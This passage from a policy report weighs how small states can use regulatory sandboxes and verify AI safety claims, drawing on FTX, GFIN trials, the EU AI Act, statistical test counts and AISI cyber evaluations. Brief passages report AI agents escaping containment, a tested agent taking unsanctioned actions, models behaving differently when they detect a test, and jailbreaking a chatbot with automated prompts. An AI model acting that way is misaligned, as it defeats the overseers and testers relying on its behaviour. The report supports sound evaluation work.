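Singapore's treatment of firms that serve only foreigners is a harder test. A crypto firm registered there could once do business abroad without oversight from MAS. Parliament passed a law to close this gap in 2022, as Blockworks reported, but the licensing requirement took effect only on 30 June 2025. MAS said in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Clarifies Regulatory Regime For Digital Token Service Providers* (2025) that it would generally not license these firms and that they must stop doing business abroad by that date. Its reasons were that the risk of money laundering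 was higher and that it couldn't effectively supervise business that took place elsewhere. In the worked example, by contrast, a state with none of the users bears no direct harm and should welcome such a firm.

This refusal might have protected FTX's customers. Singapore probably lost little by it, since MAS knew of only a very small number of such firms, while a scandal could have hurt its large financial industry. The trade-off would be different for a poorer state with no financial industry.

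MAS's decision also didn't end the activity. The Star's *MAS clarifies new digital token regulations* (2025) described providers scrambling to relocate their operations and staff before the deadline. The rule change clearly made firms move, but they were escaping a prohibition, which is a much stronger reason to move than the appeal of a sandbox.

### Do firms move for a sandbox?

There is little systematic evidence that firms choose a country for its sandbox. The studies of British firms measured how much money the firms raised, not where they would have settled without the sandbox. Ojeda Plasencia found no significant effect of sandboxes on fintech funding even in the European Economic Area, where moving to another country's sandbox should be easiest.

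Some evidence suggests that sandboxes do little to attract firms. In early 2025, Arizona's sandbox had one participant and 13 former participants from the previous five years, although the United States had no competing federal sandbox, as Allen points out. Allen also notes that American start-ups have received the vast majority of the venture capital invested in fintech since 2016, even though sandboxes are uncommon in the United States. In the third quarter of 2024, they received $2.9 billion of the $3.9 billion that venture capitalists put into generative AI, not counting OpenAI. The United States has many other attractions, so these figures don't prove that sandboxes have no effect, but they do show that capital and customers can easily outweigh a sandbox.

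A sandbox is also less suited to arbitrage than a licence like the one FTX held, because most sandboxes limit a test to a small number of local customers. Close to 100% of the users during the test are then in the host jurisdiction, which gives the host a strong reason to be careful, as in the worked example. The incentive to be lax returns if the firm uses its admission to the sandbox to win customers abroad, or if temporary relief becomes a permanent right to serve them.

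To learn more, a regulator could ask each applicant where else it had considered testing and where it would go if rejected. Two years later, it could check where the accepted and rejected firms were based. This would be cheap even for a small state, but its few applicants would provide only anecdotal evidence unless several states asked the same questions.

### The cross-border trial

Instead of competing by offering different terms, states could cooperate by testing together. The main attempt has been by the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), which the FCA helped create. Its first pilot, in 2019, involved 17 regulators. They chose eight of the 44 firms that applied to prepare test plans, but none reached a test. According to GFIN's *Cross-Border Testing* (2020), some products weren't ready, and several firms couldn't find the partners they needed outside their home markets.

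GFIN then made it easier to apply. In the pilot, a firm might have to submit up to 14 applications. For the official round, which opened in October 2020, GFIN introduced a single form, a guide to each regulator's services and a lead regulator for each firm. Twenty-three regulators took part. Of the 38 firms that applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached a live test.

Neither test involved a product for consumers. Bedrock AI, a Canadian company, tested software that searches corporate disclosures for signs of misconduct or crisis. All four regulators in that test came from Canadian provinces, so it didn't cross a national border. Business Reporting – Advisory Group, a Polish company, tested a template for sustainability reporting. Lithuania's central bank led the group of regulators for that test, which included regulators in Bahrain, Bermuda and Kazakhstan. GFIN's *The Global Financial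 Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) says that Bedrock's tool did in seconds what would take an expert several hours, but doesn't report how many problems the tool missed or how many false alarms it raised.

Software that helps firms comply with rules or helps regulators supervise them was probably the easiest kind of product to test jointly, because many of the participating countries don't require a licence for it. A lending app would have needed permission in each country.

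Each regulator set its own entry criteria, which differed widely and were the main obstacle for firms. Some regulators accepted unlicensed firms, while others required a licence or a licensed partner. Some applicants chose more than a dozen regulators but could not satisfy them. As a rough illustration, if three regulators each admitted one applicant in three, as the FCA did in its early years, and judged independently, only one applicant in 27 would be accepted by all three.

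The regulators also ran into trouble because they hadn't agreed in advance on staffing, confidentiality or how to share data, and some lacked IT experts and data analysts. The lead regulators had to coordinate firms and agencies across time zones and lent staff to the others. All 23 regulators benefited from this work, but a few did most of it, and the same problem discourages a small state from paying for safety tests.

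Allen offers a deeper reason why cooperation is hard. Common rules would probably make joint sandboxes more useful, but a state often opens a sandbox to show that it is friendlier to innovation than its neighbours. If every state offered the same terms, none would stand out. GFIN's members decided not to harmonise their rules, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it, because a network of regulators can't change national laws even if all its members want to.

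The practical reasons in GFIN's account are enough to explain the small number of tests. Regulators' desire to stand out may better explain why the network hasn't tried again with common criteria. The FCA's *Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN)* reports that the group now has more than 70 members, so regulators still see some value in talking to each other.

The applications also show where firms wanted to go. About 30 of the 38 chose Britain's FCA, and almost as many chose MAS. Hong Kong's monetary authority was chosen by 26, and the financial centres in Abu Dhabi and Dubai by 20 and 18. Firms could select several regulators on one form, so adding another took little extra effort. Even so, they mostly chose established financial centres over small states that might have given them more attention.

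### Sandbox shopping in the EU

The EU has taken the opposite approach to the Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN). The AI Act's common rules are meant to give each national sandbox the same legal effect in every member state. A firm needs to satisfy only one authority, so it may look for the least demanding one, a practice known as sandbox shopping.

Suppose each of the 27 national authorities would wrongly approve a badly tested system only 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a firm that applied to all 27 would have a 94% chance of at least one approval, even if no state deliberately lowered its standards. When one authority's approval is valid in every state, the weakest decision applies everywhere. Requiring every authority to agree would avoid this, but GFIN found that such a rule admits almost no firms.

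A small member state also has little direct reason to be strict. A country of 600,000 people has about 0.13% of the EU's population, so in the worked example it would bear 0.13 of the 100 units of harm that a product did across the EU.

Regulatory arbitrage between AI Act sandboxes is a worry based on incentives, and so far nobody has observed it. Ahern found only one working sandbox under the Act in mid-2025, so firms had no others to choose from. An assessor in another country can also find a system unsafe despite a favourable exit report, and may learn to discount reports from a careless authority. The common rules limit how much procedures can differ, but they can't make every authority equally good at examining an AI system.

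Authorities could reduce the remaining risk by telling each other which systems they have rejected and why. A rejected system would then be less likely to succeed by luck in a second application. Firms might object, but the authorities could keep the details confidential among themselves.

### What changes with AI

FTX needed a headquarters and a licence somewhere, but an AI developer already reaches users in small states without launching there, so it gains less from lighter rules there. This also makes it harder for a small state to keep a developer out. The remaining restraint is the law of the user's country. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, but if a small state passed a similar law, developers might ignore it or withdraw.

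A company's location still matters for three things. Its legal seat affects which courts and inspectors can easily reach its managers and documents. Its data centres need land, electricity and water, so some of the burden falls on people living nearby, which gives the host government more reason to consider it. Moving a data centre can give the host government some control over the computers, but it doesn't change the rules that protect users elsewhere. Location also matters for risky live trials, which are the closest of the three to what a sandbox offers.

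Of the AI sandboxes described so far, Utah's programme most clearly offers lighter rules. Utah has about 1% of the US population, like the small state in the example, but the patients in its prescription pilot live in Utah, so a dangerous renewal by Doctronic's system would harm a Utah resident. Other states can decide for themselves whether to allow the system. Utah therefore has a stronger reason to be careful than The Bahamas had with FTX.

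Many small states have no AI law to relax, so they can't attract companies by waiving rules. They are more likely to compete by offering money, data or help with testing. Singapore, for example, plans to pay part of the fees for AI tests if companies run them there. This could also add to knowledge about AI safety if companies had to share the results.

The incentive is worse for AI agents that act online. Limiting a test to 100 local customers doesn't confine the harm to them if the agent can send messages abroad, move money or hack other systems, as the agents that escaped at OpenAI and Anthropic did. A small state that hosted such a test would get most of the benefit but have only a small share of the computers at risk. Before agreeing to one, it would need evidence that the agent couldn't reach outside systems.

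## What a small state can verify for itself

A developer that wants to test an AI agent abroad will usually supply the safety evidence itself, and the host state has to decide how much of it to believe. An official can check some claims about an AI system in an afternoon, but even a government with a hundred specialists can't check others. The table sorts five common claims by what it takes to check them.

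| Claim | Access needed | Staff and money | Can a small state check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety documents exist | The documents and their issuer | An official, for a few hours | Yes |
| An application behaves acceptably on local tasks and in local languages | An account and permission to run tests | Native speakers, people who know the job and an engineer, for weeks | Yes |
| Failures are rare | The same, plus thousands of realistic cases | Months or years of checking | Only down to about one in 1,000 |
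| A frontier model lacks a dangerous ability | The model without its safeguards, ideally before release | Specialists, and months to build a test | Rarely |
| A developer's internal safeguards work | Records, staff and systems inside the company | Security auditors with legal powers | No |

### Documents and local tasks

A developer may tell a regulator that an outside firm tested its model, or that its product passed an EU conformity assessment. An official can ask for the document and call the organisation that issued it. Even without technical training, the official can catch a forged certificate or notice that a test report covers last year's version of the product. But a genuine document can still be falsely reassuring, as FTX's customers found with its Bahamian licence.

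To check whether a chatbot answers housing benefit questions correctly, a government needs an account, questions with known answers, and caseworkers to mark the replies. Singapore's tests of finished products were of this kind, and one took only about 30 hours of work.

Computing power is rarely the obstacle to evaluating AI independently. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa. One South African team used university computers and rented cloud machines, with no outside funding. Another project, led from Spain, used fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The hospitals supplied images but did not design the study or analyse the results. Adan and colleagues conclude that the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority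 over the evaluation, not hardware. A government buying an AI product can get that authority by making its own test a condition of the purchase.

### How many clean tests are enough?

It takes far more tests to show that failures are rare than to show that a product usually works. The rule of thumb used earlier for sandbox customers, three divided by the number of tests, comes from a short calculation. Suppose a product fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it. The chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

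$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The next table shows how quickly the work grows if a person needs five minutes to check each answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures allowed in a million uses | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
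| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 | 25,000 |

The work in the last row would take one person about 14 years. These figures assume that no test fails. One failure in 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

How far down the table a state needs to go depends on how much harm a failure does.

Having another large language model mark the answers, as in some of Singapore's tests, would save most of those hours but is less reliable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared a marking model with human reviewers. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In the most common kind of disagreement, the marking model accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

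Missed failures distort the calculation more than false alarms do, because people can recheck the answers that the marking model flags. If the model misses half of the failures, 300 apparently clean tests show only that the failure rate is below 2%. To estimate how many it misses, people also have to check a random sample of the answers it passed.

### Why a few firms' tests don't add up

The 3/*n* rule assumes that tests are independent, so that one result doesn't help predict another, and that they resemble real use. Three firms that each run 100 tests in a sandbox don't produce 300 independent tests. The firms may all have built on the same model, and each firm's testers will tend to ask similar questions. If every tester writes in the formal version of the local language, the tests won't show what happens when customers use slang, however many the firms run.

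Statisticians often adjust for such clusters by estimating an effective number of tests:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of tests each firm ran, and ρ measures how alike the results within one firm are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If three firms run 100 tests each and ρ is only 0.1, the effective number of tests is about 28, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. If each firm's tests always pass or fail together, the effective number is three and the upper limit is 63%. The formula treats the firms as unrelated to each other, so if they share a supplier, the effective number is even lower and the upper limit higher.

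A test result also applies only to the version of the model tested. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain that difference. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

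After an update, the count of clean tests therefore goes back to zero, unless somebody can show that the change didn't matter. A state can reduce the work by requiring suppliers to announce updates in advance. It can then ask the old and new versions the same questions and have people check only the answers that changed in substance.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a public body that uses one can decide when to replace it and avoid surprise updates. But these models are less capable. AISI found in its 2025 tests that they were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, though the gap later narrowed.

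Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so even many clean results may not predict their behaviour in use.

### Showing that a frontier model can't do something

Another question about frontier models is whether they have dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. A successful attempt shows that a model has the ability, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt, more time or extra tools might have changed the outcome.

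AISI's latest cyber test suggests that the model runs are one of the less expensive parts of such work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If the average was close to the median, the 12 runs cost roughly $2,000, which nearly any government could afford.

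Few governments could have built the network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Even so, a setup error gave the models extra starting access. AISI also needed OpenAI to provide a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, because refusals could have hidden what the model was able to do.

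OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network, but that doesn't prove it is harmless. Even developers have trouble showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the company's Critical level of cyber capability, which includes breaking into many well-defended real systems without human help. A small state with an ordinary customer account has much less evidence than OpenAI had.

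A state that borrowed a finished test would still have to contain the models it tested. AISI has published an incident report on an agent that took unsanctioned actions during a routine cyber evaluation, and in October 2026 it described changes to the security of its testing. A regulator with two engineers would struggle to run a test environment like AISI's safely.

### Safeguards inside the company

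Testers can attack a model's safeguards from outside, but they can prove only that the safeguards fail. AISI's testers used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave them instructions for making anthrax, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. A small state could try simpler attacks on a public chatbot and might well succeed, and one success would disprove a developer's claim that its chatbot always refuses harmful requests.

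A developer's internal safeguards are much harder to judge. They include controls on who can copy a model, monitoring that should catch a misbehaving agent, and rules about who can stop a launch. To check them, an inspector would have to read records, interview staff and test the systems, and would probably need legal powers to get that access. AISI has no regulatory power, and The Star reports that its researchers don't receive information about how companies train the leading models. A small state has even less leverage, so it should treat claims about internal safeguards as unverified unless a government with authority over the developer has checked them and published its findings.

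### A hundred staff, or four

AISI is one of the largest government bodies of its kind. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, and in October the government promised another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems. It still struggles to recruit, because it can pay staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

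Singapore's AI Safety Institute has much less money than AISI. It is part of Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, which received a S$50 million grant starting in October 2022. The grant is about a twelfth of AISI's £360 million and also pays for research on other technologies meant to increase trust. Researchers in Singapore interviewed for *Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (Verstappen, 2025) said they were short of computing power and local data, and that big technology companies could pay recruits significantly more.

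Kenya's AI Safety Institute is closer to what most small states could set up. Adan and colleagues found that it has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. Vij and colleagues' list of contributors to a joint test seems to include about a dozen people from Singapore and four from Kenya. The list doesn't label them by country, and the institutes may have other staff, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the size of the teams available for such work.

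If a state of 600,000 people matched Britain's £360 million in spending per head, it would have about £3.1 million. That would pay 21 people AISI's maximum salary for one year, with nothing left for computers. The state could hire fewer people for longer, but a handful of specialists can't cover hacking, biology, persuasion and local languages at once.

Legal authority matters as well as money. America's equivalent of AISI is due to receive only about $10 million this year, but the leading American developers are subject to US law, which gives the US government power over them that a foreign institute can't buy.

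Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators need freedom to judge and publish, the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to continue for several years. In their twelve projects, African teams that designed the evaluation but didn't control the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. They admit that this finding follows partly from how they define independence, but it is still a useful warning for a state that plans to rely on free computing credits, which expire.

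### Access that another government can withdraw

Staff and money are of little use if the developer won't provide the model, and most governments have no way to compel it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

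Even Britain's position depends on Washington. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred anyone who wasn't an American national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department cited reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

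The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the EU lost it days later. On 26 June, the US government let a selected group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, and Fable 5 was available worldwide from 1 July.

A state testing a benefits chatbot built on Fable 5 would have had to stop partway through, and any public service running on the model would have been down for about two and a half weeks. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the US order's application of export-control law to the mere use of a model unprecedented. The US government had a plausible reason to act quickly if a public model could help hackers. But Chatham House points out that a ban on foreign users also shuts out other countries' safety institutes,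 which weakens the evidence everyone needs in a crisis.

A small state can't stop a company from withdrawing its model, but it can prepare by owning its test questions and marking criteria. It can then run the same test on another company's model, or on an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once the state has a copy.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Small states can also borrow capacity from each other and from larger countries. The most developed attempt at this is the international network of AI institutes, which has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has published three joint tests, dated November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025.

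Vij and colleagues describe the second in detail. Singapore's institute led it and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes started with up to 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, and native speakers checked the machine translations. Singapore ran the models, a third model marked the answers, and each institute had people review the answers in one to three languages.

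On average, reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Many of the prompts were deliberately risky, so these figures don't show how often the models would fail in ordinary use. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Surprisingly, the models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages.

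Each result came from a single run, and most languages had few reviewers, so small differences between languages may not mean much. The institutes intended the exercise mainly to improve testing methods, and it was more successful at that. It gave ten languages a common procedure and showed where automatic marking goes wrong. The organisers also put the questions and measures into Moonshot, an open-source testing tool, so a country outside the network can reuse them without asking anyone.

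The third exercise tested AI agents and corrected some of these weaknesses. For example, it used two marking models instead of one, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Singapore again ran the main tests, while France and South Korea ran variations of their own. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

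The smaller members still depended on the larger ones. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any model in either exercise. They found no such record for Canada either, and Canada is a rich country, so poverty doesn't explain the pattern. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models and built the analysis tools. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Otherwise, a small state may spend its time translating and reviewing and still be unable to repeat the test alone.

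The network also has political limits. The United States didn't take part in the third exercise. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, says the institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The joint test of languages used only models that anyone could download, so it gave members no experience of negotiating for access to a closed frontier model.

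### Hired testers and other governments' findings

A state without engineers can pay a specialist firm to test AI models. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of hacking challenges. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

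The results also show why the customer needs some expertise of its own. Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so Irregular's labels didn't match what was difficult for them. A regulator who read only the headline might assume that a model struggling with medium challenges could not manage hard ones. One well-trained official who can spot such problems may be worth more to a small state than a second testing contract. Even a tester hired by the state may depend on the developer for access to the model.

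The cheapest option is to use what larger states publish. This works well for dangerous abilities, because a model that can break into a company network in Britain can do the same in Iceland. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's cyber security centre told organisations to reassess their defences, and any other country can use that advice for free.

But such findings go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's chief executive said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A small state that bases its policy on a year-old British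 report could badly underestimate the risk.

Larger states also don't publish everything. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. A bilateral agreement may help a small state join that group. Singapore and Britain signed one that covers research, international standards, safety testing methods and knowledge exchange between their institutes (GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*). Singapore could offer testing experience in return, so a state that wants the same terms needs something its partner lacks.

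### What nobody else will test

A small state's clearest contribution is knowledge of its local languages. The second joint test covered ten languages, but not Icelandic, Maltese or Samoan. A larger country has little reason to test a chatbot in a language that few of its residents speak, and it may not have the staff to notice a bad answer. In the third exercise, automatic marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, had no institute in the network. The test records can't prove that this absence caused the errors, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, but native speakers were most likely to catch them.

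Local knowledge also affects which dangers a test covers. Kenya's institute added tasks on fraud and phishing, but the other members still decided how to score them.

Borrowed tests also go wrong on law. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, found that some prompts meant to test for misuse were invalid under Canadian law. One concerned T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The poem is still protected in Britain, where copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so a model that refuses to reproduce it is correct there but overcautious in Canada. The same problem would be more serious with questions about tenants' rights, abortion or asylum, where a correct answer in one country could get someone into trouble in another.

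A state also has unusually good test material for its own public services. A benefits office knows how it decided past cases and which decisions it reversed on appeal. It could remove the personal details from 250 past cases and put each one to a chatbot in the national language and in English, which gives 500 answers. If two caseworkers each spent five minutes on every answer, the marking would take about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks of work for one person.

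If the chatbot got 10 cases wrong in English and 30 in the national language, the error rates would be 4% and 12%. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and because the cases are the same, harder questions in one language can't explain it. The office would know not to launch the chatbot in the national language yet. If it published the error rates and some of the cases, other countries that use the same underlying model would have a reason to check their own languages. The office should keep the remaining cases private, because a developer could train its next model on the published ones.

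## What a sandbox costs, and how to design one that produces safety knowledge

A sandbox takes more staff than most regulators expect. For *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), the UN Secretary-General's Special Advocate for Inclusive Finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance interviewed regulators and other experts in more than 20 countries. The study found that almost two thirds of the regulators had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. About a quarter seem to have launched one without first checking whether it was feasible or whether anyone wanted it. Regulators could have settled most of the questions that came up in sandbox tests without a live test.

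### What regulators spend

A sandbox takes up staff time long before the first firm enters it. One developing country had spent 18 months designing its sandbox when UNSGSA and CCAF reported on it. Between 10 and 15 senior managers each worked on it for about six days, and around 18 staff attended a three-day workshop. This comes to at least 114 working days, or about half a year for one person, not counting the time officials spent drafting the rules and consulting the public.

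The number of staff who run a sandbox once it opens varies widely. A regulator in one rich country used the equivalent of 10 full-time staff, while another had a single person, which limited what its sandbox could do. Sierra Leone's central bank had three full-time staff and help from senior managers. Its first cohort had four firms, so if that cohort took a year, each firm took about nine months of staff time.

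Published budgets are less reliable. In 2019 the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor (CGAP) and the World Bank sent a survey to 62 financial regulators, and 31 replied. They reported between one and 25 full-time staff and costs from $25,000 to more than $1 million. CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* suggests the range is wide partly because only some regulators counted salaries. The World Bank's range for emerging and developing economies, $25,000 to $100,000, may also leave out much of the staff cost.

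Suppose a small state employs three sandbox officials, as Sierra Leone did, at an invented cost of $60,000 each, or $180,000 a year in total. If it admits one firm every five years, the rate estimated earlier for a state of 600,000 people, each admission costs $900,000. A permanent sandbox team therefore makes little sense for a state that size. The World Bank describes a cheaper arrangement: a very small core staff brings in experts from other departments when needed. Jamaica's central bank works this way.

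### Cheaper ways to learn

Allen warns policymakers against considering how to design a sandbox before asking whether they need one. The table compares the main options for a small state. Its staffing entries for innovation offices and national sandboxes draw on regulators' own accounts, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Option | Staff needed | What the regulator can learn | Main gap |
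|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation office | Two or three people to start | What firms are planning and where the rules are unclear | How products behave |
| Rule change or lighter licence open to all firms | Lawyers for some months, then ordinary supervisors | How a whole class of firms performs, if the licence requires reports | Little information before launch |
| Commissioned outside test | One official, plus the tester's fee | One product's error rate on chosen tasks | How real users react |
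| Mandatory incident reports | A few people to read and check them | Harms across the market, including at firms that would never volunteer | Harms that firms miss or hide |
| Shared sandbox | Part of a joint team | How real users react, with more firms to choose from | States must agree on entry criteria |
| National sandbox | Three people or more | How real users react | Few firms in a small market |

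An innovation office reaches far more firms than a sandbox for the same effort. In CGAP and World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019), sandboxes had accepted 200 firms, compared with 1,390 for innovation offices. In Singapore, few of the firms that asked for help needed a test. MAS gave guidance to 140 organisations in connection with its sandbox, and 40 of them applied. About 30 of the applicants later withdrew or went ahead without the sandbox.

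Offices can change rules too. The Dutch financial markets authority amended its interpretation of some rules after talking to firms through its innovation hub. But an office needs staff who understand the technology. Innovators in one country told UNSGSA and CCAF that officials didn't understand it well enough to give useful advice.

Morocco's central bank considered a sandbox and decided against it. It preferred to regulate institutions evenly rather than one by one, and found the results in other countries inconclusive. Most of the applications it had received already fitted existing law, and the rest required a change to the banking law. A firm that needed the change could have passed its test and still had to wait for parliament before it could operate. The bank instead chose a single contact point for fintech firms and gradual changes to its rules. The same reasoning applies to AI in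 a state where nearly every product is already lawful.

An outside test is usually better value than a sandbox for measuring how often a product makes mistakes. SoftServe's test of the hospital summariser in Singapore took about 30 hours. Sierra Leone may have spent nine months on each sandbox firm, enough time for about 40 tests of that size, although hiring a tester and preparing the data also take time.

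Mandatory reports are the only option in the table that can show how common a harm is among firms that would never volunteer. They needn't be expensive. Rwanda's central bank built a system that takes data directly from the computers of more than 600 supervised institutions, in some cases every 15 minutes, while its payments sandbox had a single firm. But this works for loans and payments because the institutions already record them. A bank's computers don't record when its chatbot misleads somebody. An AI incident rule would have to define an incident and require firms to report how many people used the product. Requiring these reports would also take a law, except where the government is the customer and can put the duty in the contract.

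When a question does depend on how real people behave, small states can share the cost of a sandbox. In March 2020 the central banks of Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, the Solomon Islands, Timor-Leste, Tonga and Vanuatu launched guidelines for a regional sandbox so that firms could deal with them as one bloc. These seven had much more in common than the 23 regulators in GFIN's cross-border trial. The World Bank expected their similar economies and shared priorities to help, though in 2020 it thought it too early to judge the results.

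A small state should therefore start with an advice desk and tests of the AI its own offices buy. It needs a sandbox only if a live test could answer a question that cheaper methods can't, and a law or serious risk stops a firm from simply launching.

### Building the scheme around a question

Most regulators that run sandboxes wait for firms to apply and then look for something to learn from them. The FCA's first-year review reported how quickly one firm's money transfers arrived, but not how often they failed. A regulator interested in safety should first write down its question, then look for firms that can help answer it.

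The policy-testing sandbox, as UNSGSA and CCAF call it, is a precedent. MAS describes its sandbox as a way to find out whether a particular rule should change, rather than whether a product will sell. The method works equally well for questions about harm, such as how often debt chatbots give advice that leaves people worse off. To answer that question, the regulator would have to drop the novelty test and admit several similar, established products.

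It should also state in advance how many tests it will run and what result would count as failure. Without a threshold, almost any default rate would fit a verdict like the one on Upstart's lending model, that defaults stayed under control.

The regulator should choose the tester, which it does not do in Singapore's assurance sandbox. The firm can still pay for the testing through a fee to the regulator, which then hires the tester. Such a fee would be unusual, since only one regulator in the 2019 survey charged even an application fee. The state could pay it for start-ups, the firms it is most likely to deter.

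Firms should agree to have their results published when they enter the sandbox, before anyone knows what those results are. The terms should also cover firms that drop out. The regulator can hold back the details of a security flaw until the firm has fixed it. But the number of users and failures, and the fact that a firm left early, would not help an attacker.

A firm that stays in the market should keep reporting for a year or two after leaving the sandbox. A short quarterly report on the same few measures would be enough.

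Canada's crypto platforms kept their temporary exemptions for years because the general rules weren't ready when the tests ended. Colombia's financial regulator planned for this by giving each firm that completes its test a two-year temporary licence, while the regulator decides whether to adopt the related rule change for everybody. By 2020 it had issued several rules this way, including rules on cloud computing and QR codes. The World Bank doesn't say what happens to a firm if the regulator decides against the change. A safer design would make the relief lapse automatically and require the firm to set aside enough money to repay its customers.

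The tests themselves can be short. The World Bank found time limits ranging from two weeks to two years and recommends three months to a year, with an optional extension.

The scheme needs an end date too. Australia's first sandbox attracted one start-up in seven months, and the government responded by loosening its conditions. A review might have asked whether the country needed a sandbox. Norway's data protection authority commissioned the outside evaluation of its own AI sandbox, Agenda Kaupang's *Evaluering av Datatilsynet sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), which appeared about two and a half years after the sandbox opened. It would be better for a national audit office to commission the review, since it has no stake in the result. The reviewers should ask how many tests answered their question, what decisions followed, and whether a cheaper method would have done as well. If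 the scheme closes unless the government renews it, officials can't extend it by doing nothing.

### A benefits chatbot in two languages

Suppose a state of 600,000 people wants a chatbot to answer questions about housing and child benefits in English and the national language. Other governments have tried similar tools. The New Zealand government's *Humanising the machine* describes a pilot of an AI search assistant with the public. In a Canadian government chatbot trial, people used 19 languages besides English and French. Queries in those languages made up 8.4% of the total and got less accurate answers than queries in English or French (Canadian Digital Service, 2025). In one month, 12% of the questions were only one or two words long.

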